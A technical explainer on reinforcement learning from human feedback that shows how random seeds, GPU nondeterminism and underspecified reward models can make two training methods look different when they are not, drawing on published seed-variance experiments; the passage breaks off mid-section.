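# How random seeds and underspecified reward models produce false differences between RLHF methods

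## How RLHF works and where randomness enters it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs, for goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any output a numerical score. The AI system then learns to produce outputs that score well. Researchers first applied the modern form of the method to agents in Atari games in 2017 and to language models from 2019, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one component of post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

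Every stage of RLHF uses random numbers, so two teams that follow the same recipe on the same data end up with different models. A researcher comparing two training methods can mistake this kind of difference for an effect of the methods.

### From base model to reward model

A developer starts with a base model, a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A base model asked for the capital of France may continue with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model further on example prompts with good answers. The developer then samples several responses to each of many prompts and asks people which they prefer. The datasets can be modest in size. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts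 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small new output layer. When Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, they gave this layer random initial weights. They used the single number it produced at the token that ends the response as the reward.

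To train that number they used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. If y⁺ is the response that the person chose and y⁻ the one rejected, the loss for that comparison is

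loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Training lowers the average of this loss over all the comparisons, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. This means raw scores from two reward models are not comparable until they share a zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues set one by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

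### Using the scores

The language model that now learns to score well is the policy. It starts as the fine-tuned model, and training seeks the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward over prompts and the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the policy. A large β keeps the policy close to π_ref. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on a fixed set of comparisons, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses become less like the ones in that set.

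The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training. A developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This also moves the output distribution, though not far, since its KL divergence from the original is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic algorithm for the full objective. It samples responses, scores them, and raises or lowers the probability of their tokens depending on whether the outcome was better or worse than a separate value model predicted. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability too far in one update. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set that limit at a 20% change in the probability ratio.

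Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but drops its value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one by its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the policy, using β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) in place of the reward model's score. In its basic form, it needs no newly sampled responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the derivation, which relies on an exact formula linking any reward function to its optimal policy.

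For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with a program that tests whether the answer is right. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Tulu 3* (2024) used PPO for it. Preference-trained reward models are still in use. According to Lambert, the DeepSeek-R1 recipe ends with a stage that combines their rewards with verifiable ones.

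The last step is evaluation. Huang and colleagues reported a win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-3.5 judged their model's summary better than one written by a person. Others use benchmarks with known answers, or a larger reward model not used in training.

### What a seed changes at each stage

A seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom number generator, the routine that supplies a program with its "random" numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence. One seed often controls all the randomness in a script. For example, the sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) passes a single seed to the generators of Python, NumPy and PyTorch. This is convenient, but a researcher who changes the seed changes every random choice at once and cannot tell which one affected the result.

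In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) trained agents on the Atari game Breakout, using a separate random number generator for each source of randomness, including exploration and data sampling. They varied one source at a time while holding the rest fixed, and found that a single source was enough to change performance substantially. The same separation works for each stage of RLHF.

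In pretraining, the seed sets the network's initial weights and the sample of text it learns from. Eisenstein and colleagues isolated the effect of this seed by pretraining five T5 models at each of three sizes, varying only the seed within each size. Most groups cannot afford to do this. A group that downloads a base model gets the result of one pretraining seed and doesn't see what another would have produced. Supervised fine-tuning adds a smaller source of randomness, the order of the examples.

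In reward modelling, the fine-tuning seed sets the random weights of the new output layer and the order of the training comparisons. It would also control dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but Huang and colleagues disabled dropout throughout because it makes token probabilities irreproducible, which disrupts PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned each of their pretrained models five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. These were about equally accurate on familiar comparisons but scored unfamiliar text differently, a condition called underspecification.

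During policy training, the policy seed sets the order of the prompts and, most importantly, which responses the policy samples. The rewards for those responses change the policy, which then produces the next batch. Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as a cascading effect, in which a small early difference between two agents grows as their experiences diverge. The reward model's seed also affects the policy through the scores and sometimes through the value model. The InstructGPT team, for example, initialised PPO's value model from the reward model, so quirks of the reward model could carry over into the value model.

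Some methods have fewer sources of randomness. Basic DPO has no reward-model seed and samples no responses during training, so the remaining sources are the order of the data and any variation the starting model inherited from earlier training. Using verifiable rewards removes the reward-model seed but keeps all the randomness from sampling responses.

Evaluation also involves randomness, since most evaluators sample answers instead of always taking the most likely token. This noise is the easiest to deal with, because an evaluator can test the same finished model ten times and average the results. But retesting does not show how the model would have turned out under a different training seed. Lambert draws this distinction and adds that developers can benefit from training noise by running several seeds on their best settings and keeping the strongest model. This is sensible when building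 a product, but in a comparison of methods it favours whichever method got more attempts.

### Why a fixed seed need not repeat a run

Fixing every seed often does not make a run exactly repeatable on graphics processors (GPUs), because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. A GPU splits long sums among many cores, and the seed does not set the order in which the partial sums are added together.

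During training, this nondeterminism arises mainly in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight. *DASH* (2026) traces it to attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. Several cores each hold part of the same sum, and in the usual implementation each adds its part when it finishes, so the order varies between runs. *FoldAttention* (2026) tested two widely used versions of this code by calling each three times on the same input. FlashAttention-3 returned identical bits for 1 of 73 input shapes, and FlashAttention-4 for 3 of 141.

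Text generation varies for a different reason. The forward pass gives the same result for the same batch of requests, but the batch size affects how the GPU divides the sums, and on a shared server the batch size depends on other users' requests. Thinking Machines sent one prompt about Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found that the type and number of GPUs also change outputs, even with the seed fixed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different GPU designs may use different routines for the same multiplication.

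Training can magnify differences in the last decimal place. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) trained a share-picking system with PPO and found that repeated runs with the same seed, the same device and bit-identical initial weights covered 70% of the range of test returns found across 100 seeds. That system holds only its top-ranked shares, so a tiny change in a score can swap one holding for another, and the 70% figure can't be assumed to hold for language models. Sampling text also involves thresholds, though, because each token is either chosen or not.

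A training run can be repeated exactly, though this can slow it down. *eTracer* (2026) obtained bit-identical training runs on matching hardware by fixing every seed and forcing deterministic routines. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using deterministic code for both training and text generation with minimal loss of speed. In reinforcement learning, the sampler and the trainer must also match numerically. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* achieved this for a small Qwen3 model, but the run took 2.4 times as long as the ordinary version. Newer systems such as *Detent* (2026) aim to make text generation deterministic with almost no slowdown.

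A deterministic program returns the same result every time, even if that result is unusually good or bad, so determinism does not make a single run more representative. It helps with finding bugs and checking someone else's exact figures, but it does not show what another seed would have given.

### Two labs, opposite verdicts

A run is one pass through training to a final score, with one set of random choices. An arm is one of the methods an experiment compares, together with all the runs made with it. The method effect is the difference between two methods' average scores over all the seeds a lab might have drawn.

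Suppose method A would average a win rate of 60.5% over all those seeds and method B 60.0%, so the method effect is half a percentage point in A's favour. Two labs each compare the methods, using one run of each.

| | Lab 1 | Lab 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A: average + luck of the seed | 60.5 + 1.5 = 62.0 | 60.5 − 1.5 = 59.0 |
| Method B: average + luck of the seed | 60.0 − 1.0 = 59.0 | 60.0 + 1.0 = 61.0 |
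| Observed difference, A − B | +3.0 | −2.0 |

Lab 1 reports that A wins by three points, and Lab 2 reports that B wins by two. Both ran their experiments correctly. The difference each lab observed is the method effect plus the difference in luck between the two arms. That gives 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 points in Lab 1 and 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 points in Lab 2. The 2.5 points are a spurious difference, meaning one that comes from the seeds drawn and not from the methods. Each lab has only one score per arm, not the averages in the table, so it can't separate the method effect from the effect of the seeds.

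Using the same seed for both methods would not rule out a false difference between them, because they soon sample different responses, and the same random numbers then affect the two runs differently. Using the same reward model for both would not rule it out either, because that model comes from one random training run, and its errors may happen to favor one method.

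## Why preference data do not determine one reward model

Two reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well and still give different scores. Sometimes the scores differ only by the same constant for every response to a prompt, which rarely matters. Underspecification is more serious because the models then agree on responses like those in the training data but disagree on others.

### Adding a constant for each prompt

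Adding the same amount C(x) to every score for a prompt x leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, because it cancels:

[r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

Comparison data cannot determine C(x), but C(x) does not affect which policy is optimal for a single reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this: adding C(x) to the reward changes the training objective by the same amount for every policy, the average of C(x). Best-of-n still selects the same response, and GRPO removes C(x) when it subtracts the group average. PPO also has the same optimum, though the paper notes that its updates can become very noisy if nothing corrects for C(x).

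The constant does matter when a developer combines several reward models by taking their minimum or median score. Suppose model 1 gives responses P and Q scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and model 2 gives them −1 and 1. The minimum is −1 for P and −0.5 for Q, so Q wins. Now add 10 to both of model 2's scores. Its preferences don't change, but the minimum is now 0.5 for P and −0.5 for Q, so P wins. Both minimums now come from model 1, only because its zero point is lower. With three models whose zero points are far apart, the median is always the score from the model with the middle zero point. Averaging avoids this problem because the constants shift every response's average by the same amount.

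With the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues use to set a shared zero point, the loss for each comparison becomes

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η · (r⁺ + r⁻)²,

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and η is a small positive number. The first term depends only on the difference between the scores and the second only on their sum, so training can centre a pair on zero without changing its gap. Anyone copying the formula from the paper should check the sign, since the paper prints a plus in front of the penalty in an objective that training maximises, where it should be a minus. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, already have a fixed zero point and need no penalty.

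### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give the standard account of underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same error on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details such as the seed then determine which model a developer gets. This becomes a problem under distribution shift, when the inputs are unlike the training data and the models no longer behave alike.

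D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, which shows up when identically trained models fail differently, from a flaw in the training data that misleads every model. They illustrate such a flaw with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the label in the training images, so any model with the best possible accuracy would have used them, and retraining with a new seed would have reproduced the fault.

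To look for it, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

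Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data therefore does not solve the problem. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) show in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without further assumptions, held-out accuracy cannot identify which model will do best on unfamiliar inputs. They trained three models to answer questions about photographs, forcing each to rely on different visual clues. The three models gave identical answers to most training and validation questions.

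### A worked example with correctness and length

Suppose a reward model has only two weights, a for correctness and b for length:

r = a · (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) + b · (length in hundreds of words).

Each training pair contains one correct and one wrong answer. In 98 of every 100 pairs the correct answer is 100 words longer, and in the other 2 the answers are equally long. Raters choose the correct answer 90% of the time. If the reward model gives weight a to correctness and weight b to an extra 100 words, the correct answer scores a + b higher in the 98 pairs. The loss on those pairs is lowest when σ(a + b) = 0.9, which gives a + b = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Any a and b with this sum fit those pairs equally well.

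| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on correctness, a | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Weight per 100 words, b | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Correct answer's lead when it is 100 words longer | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Correct answer's lead at equal length | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Agreement with raters on held-out pairs | 90% | 90% |
| New case: score of a correct answer of 100 words | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| New case: score of a wrong answer of 400 words | 0.8 | 7.2 |

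Both models score the correct answer higher in every held-out pair, so they have the same accuracy. On the new pair, model A scores the correct answer 1.4 points higher than the wrong one, while model B scores the wrong answer 5 points higher.

The seed can determine whether training produces model A or model B. In the 98 pairs, the loss depends only on a + b, so each gradient descent step changes both weights by the same amount, and a − b keeps its random starting value. If we ignore the 2 equal-length pairs, a run that starts at a = 0.9 and b = −0.9 ends as model A, and a run that starts at a = −0.7 and b = 0.7 ends as model B.

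The equal-length pairs favour model A only weakly. Its average loss over all 100 pairs is 0.325, against 0.330 for model B. With enough training, both runs would converge to a = 2.2 and b = 0 whatever their seeds. But developers usually stop reward-model training after one or a few passes through the data, long before such a small difference in loss would make the runs converge.

Length and quality are less tightly linked in real preference data than in the example. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested the rule "always choose the longer response" and found that it beat chance on every dataset examined, but only slightly. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that chosen responses were generally longer across 14 common datasets. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the average difference in length was under three words. Reward models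 can still rely heavily on length. Those in *A Long Way to Go* had modest accuracy, yet their scores correlated strongly with length.

A test that separates the two features can distinguish model A from model B. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes such a test for school maths problems. The test gives a reward model a concise correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer padded to an average of 477 words.

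### Finite data, correlated features and the base model

Reward models have far more parameters than training examples, so many different parameter settings can fit the data perfectly. The smallest reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained had 220 million parameters, and for the dialogue task they learned from about 22,000 comparisons, or one per 10,000 parameters.

D'Amour and colleagues analysed this case in a simple network whose first layer is random and fixed. Two networks with different draws of that layer had indistinguishable error on data like the training data. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to increase one network's error, roughly tripled that error and barely affected the other network's.

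More comparisons help most when they separate features that usually occur together. A label records which response won but not why, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, so training has to infer the reason from many similar pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured the effect of having few pairs that separate two features. They took responses with known scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preference labels from a fixed formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then trained reward models on datasets that differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated.

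| Correlation in training data | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar data | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy where the correlation is reversed | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar data fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only this accuracy would have missed most of the damage. The correlation in the full dataset, UltraFeedback, is 0.63.

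In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) make the same point mathematically. They bound the error in a reward model's score gaps by a term that shrinks with more data, divided by a quantity they call connectivity. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. It is close to zero when some combination of features hardly varies between the responses that people compared. In the length example, that combination is roughly correctness minus length. The smallest eigenvalue is about 0.01 and the largest about 1.97, so the data provide almost 200 times as much information about the sum of the weights as about their difference.

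They also tested the idea on real data by training a single linear layer on top of a frozen Llama model, once for each of four datasets, with 10,000 comparisons each time. They evaluated all four versions on the same test data from UltraFeedback. The two datasets with the lowest connectivity to the test data gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%, and the other two gave 78.4% and 82.2%. Results also varied most between seeds for the dataset with the lowest connectivity, though four datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

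The third reason preference data do not determine one reward model is that the result also depends on the base model. A reward model starts from the features its base model learned in pretraining, and features that are already prominent are easier to use. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings. All 100 models performed about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgments. However, the correlation between each model's gender-occupation associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another. Eisenstein and colleagues note that mathematical estimates of a reward model's uncertainty usually account only for the limited number of comparisons and omit this effect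 of pretraining.

### Errors that more seeds do not remove

Label noise comes from raters' mistakes, and every reward model trained on a dataset learns from the same mistakes. In the length example, suppose there are only 100 training pairs, and a rater picks the wrong answer in one of the 2 equal-length pairs. The labels on those two pairs then cancel out, so the best-fitting weight on correctness is zero, and a fully trained model would reach that weight from any seed. With raters who are right 90% of the time, this happens in 18% of such datasets, and the remedy is to collect more labels.

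Disagreement between raters is different again, because nobody has made a mistake. If half of them prefer a short answer and half a long one, Bradley-Terry training gives the two answers equal scores, just as it would if nobody had a preference. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, consider reward models that estimate both an average score r and a spread s for each response. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

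Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every r and every s leaves this unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot fix the size of the spread. The authors prove that two extra labels per response are enough, each recording whether its quality exceeds a set threshold. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result by Qin and colleagues, that pairwise choices cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a varied group of raters, and that this requires rankings of three or more responses.

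A single score may also be unable to fit the preferences, for instance when people prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry training then converges on the closest preferences that a single score can produce. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when a single score could explain the data and 6.6 points when none could.

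Retraining reward models on the same data with new seeds helps to distinguish underspecification from shared errors. If a response's ranking changes between seeds, the data did not determine that ranking. If all the models make the same error, the cause may be the labels, the model family or a bias common to all the runs.

### What the theory of partial identifiability establishes

A reward function is partially identifiable when even unlimited data narrow it down only to a set of candidates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) derives these sets for several kinds of data. It treats a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The use of the reward is another function g, such as one that returns the optimal policy.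 The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). By this test, the ambiguity in the constant C(x) is harmless when a policy is trained on one reward model, but not when it is trained on the minimum of several.

Their theorems apply to agents that move step by step through a finite set of states. If raters err as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, more often when two options are close in value, then unlimited comparisons of stretches of behaviour, including single steps, determine the reward of every possible step. Comparisons of whole episodes leave more undetermined, including the reward of any step the agent can never reach.

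Error-free comparisons are less informative than noisy ones because they show only which option is better. With Bradley-Terry noise, the share of raters who choose an option also shows the size of the reward gap. A 60% share implies a gap of 0.4, and a 90% share implies a gap of 2.2.

The result closest to underspecification is about using a learned reward in a new setting. Skalse and colleagues write that if the agent can reach very different states there, the learned reward will mostly depend on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others. The situation is similar when a policy starts producing responses unlike any that people compared to train the reward model.

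These results do not predict how much reward models will vary between seeds. The theorems assume unlimited data, and the authors leave finite datasets to future work. The theorems also describe which rewards fit the data, not which one a training run will return. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that unlimited data would have separated the two features in their experiment. With the data they had, their reward models did badly when the correlation reversed.

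Runs with different seeds can also produce similar reward models even when the data fit many different ones. Teney and colleagues found that different starting weights do not always produce significantly different models. In the length example, if every run started with both weights at zero and stopped early, they would all end near a = b = 1.1. All the reward models would then score the wrong 400-word answer at about 4.4 and the correct one at about 2.2.

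## How much reward models that differ only by seed disagree

Many different reward models can fit the same preference data, but we have to train them and compare them to find out how much they differ from one run to another. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with their 25 reward models for each task and model size, which they made by pretraining T5 five times and fine-tuning each pretrained model five times.

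### Nearly equal accuracy

The 25 models covered three tasks. For TL;DR, the reward models learned from people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and for HELPFULNESS, from comparisons of a digital assistant's replies. For XSum/NLI, they learned from labels on single examples to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source. The table gives average accuracy on data similar to their training data, with the standard deviation over the 25 models.

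| Task | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 71.4% ± 0.8 |
| HELPFULNESS | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 69.2% ± 0.6 |
| XSum/NLI | 86.7% ± 0.9 | 88.3% ± 1.2 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

Two of the largest TL;DR reward models that differ only by seed would typically differ by about one percentage point in accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues used the same validation data to choose each model's best checkpoint and to report its accuracy, which may have made the scores slightly more similar.

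Similar accuracy only loosely limits how often two reward models disagree. Two models that are each 71.4% accurate are each wrong on 28.6% of the comparisons. Their disagreement can therefore range from zero, if they are wrong on the same comparisons, to 57.2%, if their errors never overlap.

### Different top picks from the same responses

Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to measure how much the reward models disagreed. They sampled responses from the fine-tuned language model, before any reinforcement learning, and checked how often two reward models gave the same response the highest score. With 16 responses per prompt, two random picks would match 6% of the time.

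| Task and size | Agreement, same pretraining | Agreement, different pretrainings |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| HELPFULNESS, 220 million | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| HELPFULNESS, 770 million | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| HELPFULNESS, 3 billion | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Two models from different pretrainings chose different responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Each figure in the last column is an average over 250 pairs of models, but the models come from only five pretrainings, so another five could give a somewhat different average.

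Agreement falls sharply as the number of responses per prompt grows. With two responses, the 3-billion-parameter TL;DR reward models agreed 78% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs and 86% if they came from the same one. With 64 responses, those rates were 26% and 43%.

The two-response figures can be turned into a correlation. If two models' scores for the responses to a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the models agree on a random pair with probability

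1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The correlation between reward models is about 0.77 when their pretraining differs and 0.90 when it is the same. Even models with the same pretraining picked different best responses out of 16 43% of the time. The top few responses tend to have similar scores, so a small difference between models can change which one comes first.

For the same reason, a different pick is not necessarily much worse. Eisenstein and colleagues also scored each reward model's picks with the other reward models. For the 3-billion-parameter TL;DR models, a randomly sampled summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.88 under the model that picked it, 2.63 under models from the same pretraining and 2.35 under models from other pretrainings. The improvement was therefore 2.21 points under the model that picked the summary and 1.68 points, about three quarters as much, under models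 from other pretrainings. On HELPFULNESS, with 32 responses, the improvement under models from other pretrainings was about 81% of that under the model that picked the response.

Some shrinkage of this kind is inevitable, because taking the highest of 64 scores favours responses that the model has overrated, and another model will not overrate all of the same ones. The reward models mostly scored the chosen responses above average, but differed in how far above and in which response they ranked first. Their agreement falls further when a policy is trained on one of them with reinforcement learning.

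### Why the pretraining seed matters

In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, the five base models started pretraining from different weights and saw different documents, because no run completed a full pass through the text collection. Changing only the fine-tuning seed affected a much shorter stage of training, which started from identical pretrained weights.

Two base models may represent "this summary is accurate" and "this summary copies the post" with different strengths, and the same comparisons can then push their reward models towards different features. Two fine-tunings of one base model start with the same features at the same strengths, so they are more likely to extrapolate similarly. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't show whether the initial weights or the sample of text mattered more, because one seed controlled both.

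In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) already suspected that a shared base model makes reward models too similar. They wanted to use disagreement between reward models to find comparisons the models were likely to get wrong. They built each ensemble from copies of a single pretrained model with 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They gave each copy a new random output layer and fine-tuned the whole network on a different random half of the comparisons of Reddit summaries.

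To know the right answers exactly, they trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then drew artificial labels from those predictions, trained an ensemble on a subset of the data, and checked whether the ensemble disagreed most where its error was largest. The rank correlation between disagreement and error ranged from 0.25 with three models to 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error. Leaving out the random halving of the data made no significant difference.

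Gleave and Irving also tested whether the disagreement could help choose training data. They picked for labelling the 4,096 comparisons on which the ensemble disagreed most, but the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. So if reward models trained from the same base with different seeds agree, that is little evidence that they are right.

Gleave and Irving suspected that reward models disagree less when they share a pretraining run, but they had no second run to test this with. The T5 experiment used more than one, and its results support the suspicion: reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more. The experiment did not repeat Gleave and Irving's test of whether disagreement predicts error.

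Their paper also includes data on the effect of the fine-tuning seed. They trained reward models on the full dataset with five seeds at each size and gave 95% confidence intervals for the average accuracy. The standard deviation between runs, s, can be calculated from these intervals, because the half-width for five runs is 2.78 · s/√5.

| Size | Reddit summaries: accuracy and interval | Implied s | News summaries: accuracy and interval | Implied s |
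|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 60.7% ± 2.1 | 1.7 points | 58.7% ± 3.6 | 2.9 points |
| 417 million | 61.8% ± 3.0 | 2.4 points | 61.4% ± 5.0 | 4.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 64.8% ± 1.6 | 1.3 points | 65.9% ± 3.3 | 2.6 points |

The models had trained only on Reddit summaries, and at every size their accuracy varied more on news summaries than on Reddit ones. Part of the extra variation may come from the news test set being smaller, with 2,284 comparisons to Reddit's roughly 50,000. Even on Reddit summaries, accuracy varied more than in the T5 experiment, where the standard deviation was at most 0.8 points although the pretraining seed varied too. The spread evidently depends on the training recipe, so a group cannot assume that another group's figure applies to its own reward models.

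### The fine-tuning seed matters more in larger models

Eisenstein and colleagues report that reward models from different pretrainings disagree more than those that share a pretraining, even at larger scales. Their figures support this, but also show that as models grow, the effect of the fine-tuning seed gets closer to that of the pretraining seed.

The responses a reward model picks get lower scores from reward models with different pretraining than from the model itself. This drop has two parts. The first is the drop when the scoring model shares the pretraining and differs only in its fine-tuning seed. The second is the further drop when the pretraining also differs. The table uses the largest number of responses tested, 64 for TL;DR and 32 for HELPFULNESS.

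| Task and size | Drop from a new fine-tuning seed | Further drop from a new pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| HELPFULNESS, 220 million | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| HELPFULNESS, 770 million | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| HELPFULNESS, 3 billion | 0.20 | 0.13 |

In the smallest reward models, changing the pretraining seed adds about two to three times as much disagreement as changing the fine-tuning seed. At 3 billion parameters, the two add about the same amount on TL;DR, and the fine-tuning seed adds more on HELPFULNESS.

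The top picks follow the same pattern. Among the smallest TL;DR models, changing only the fine-tuning seed changed the best-of-16 pick on 30.5% of prompts, and changing both seeds changed it on 55.3%. Among the largest, the figures were 43.3% and 60.0%. Changing the fine-tuning seed alone therefore produced 55% as much disagreement as changing both seeds at the smallest size and 72% as much at the largest. On HELPFULNESS, this ratio rose from 64% to 80%.

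Groups that can't afford pretraining could therefore observe most of the disagreement at 3 billion parameters by repeating only the fine-tuning. But three sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a trend, and it may not continue in larger models.

### Ten output layers on one Gemma model

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, 2025) report substantial disagreement among ten identically configured reward models trained independently on the same data. Their measurement uses Gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google.

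However, the ten models share all their weights except those in their output layers. According to the paper's appendix, the team first trained one reward model on a mix of public preference datasets, stopping when its loss reached 0.3. They then added nine output layers to the original one, froze the rest of the network, and trained only the ten output layers for half a pass through the data. Each layer has 2,048 weights. All ten received the same features and were trained on the comparisons in the same order, so they differ mainly in their random starting weights. The team has reported on this ensemble more than once, but the reports count as a single measurement.

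Banerjee and colleagues tested the ten reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected response. They calculated the variance of the ten scores for each preferred response. This variance averaged more than 4 in all four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning), which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points or more.

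This figure is a poor measure of disagreement about preferences, because it includes shifts that apply equally to both responses to a prompt and don't affect which one wins. These shifts cancel in the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' rewards. The team found that the variance of this gap was also substantial, so the ten layers differ by more than such shifts.

The two kinds of variance are linked. If the preferred and rejected responses each have score variance v, and a layer's scores for the two have correlation ρ across the ten layers, then

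variance of the gap = 2v(1 − ρ).

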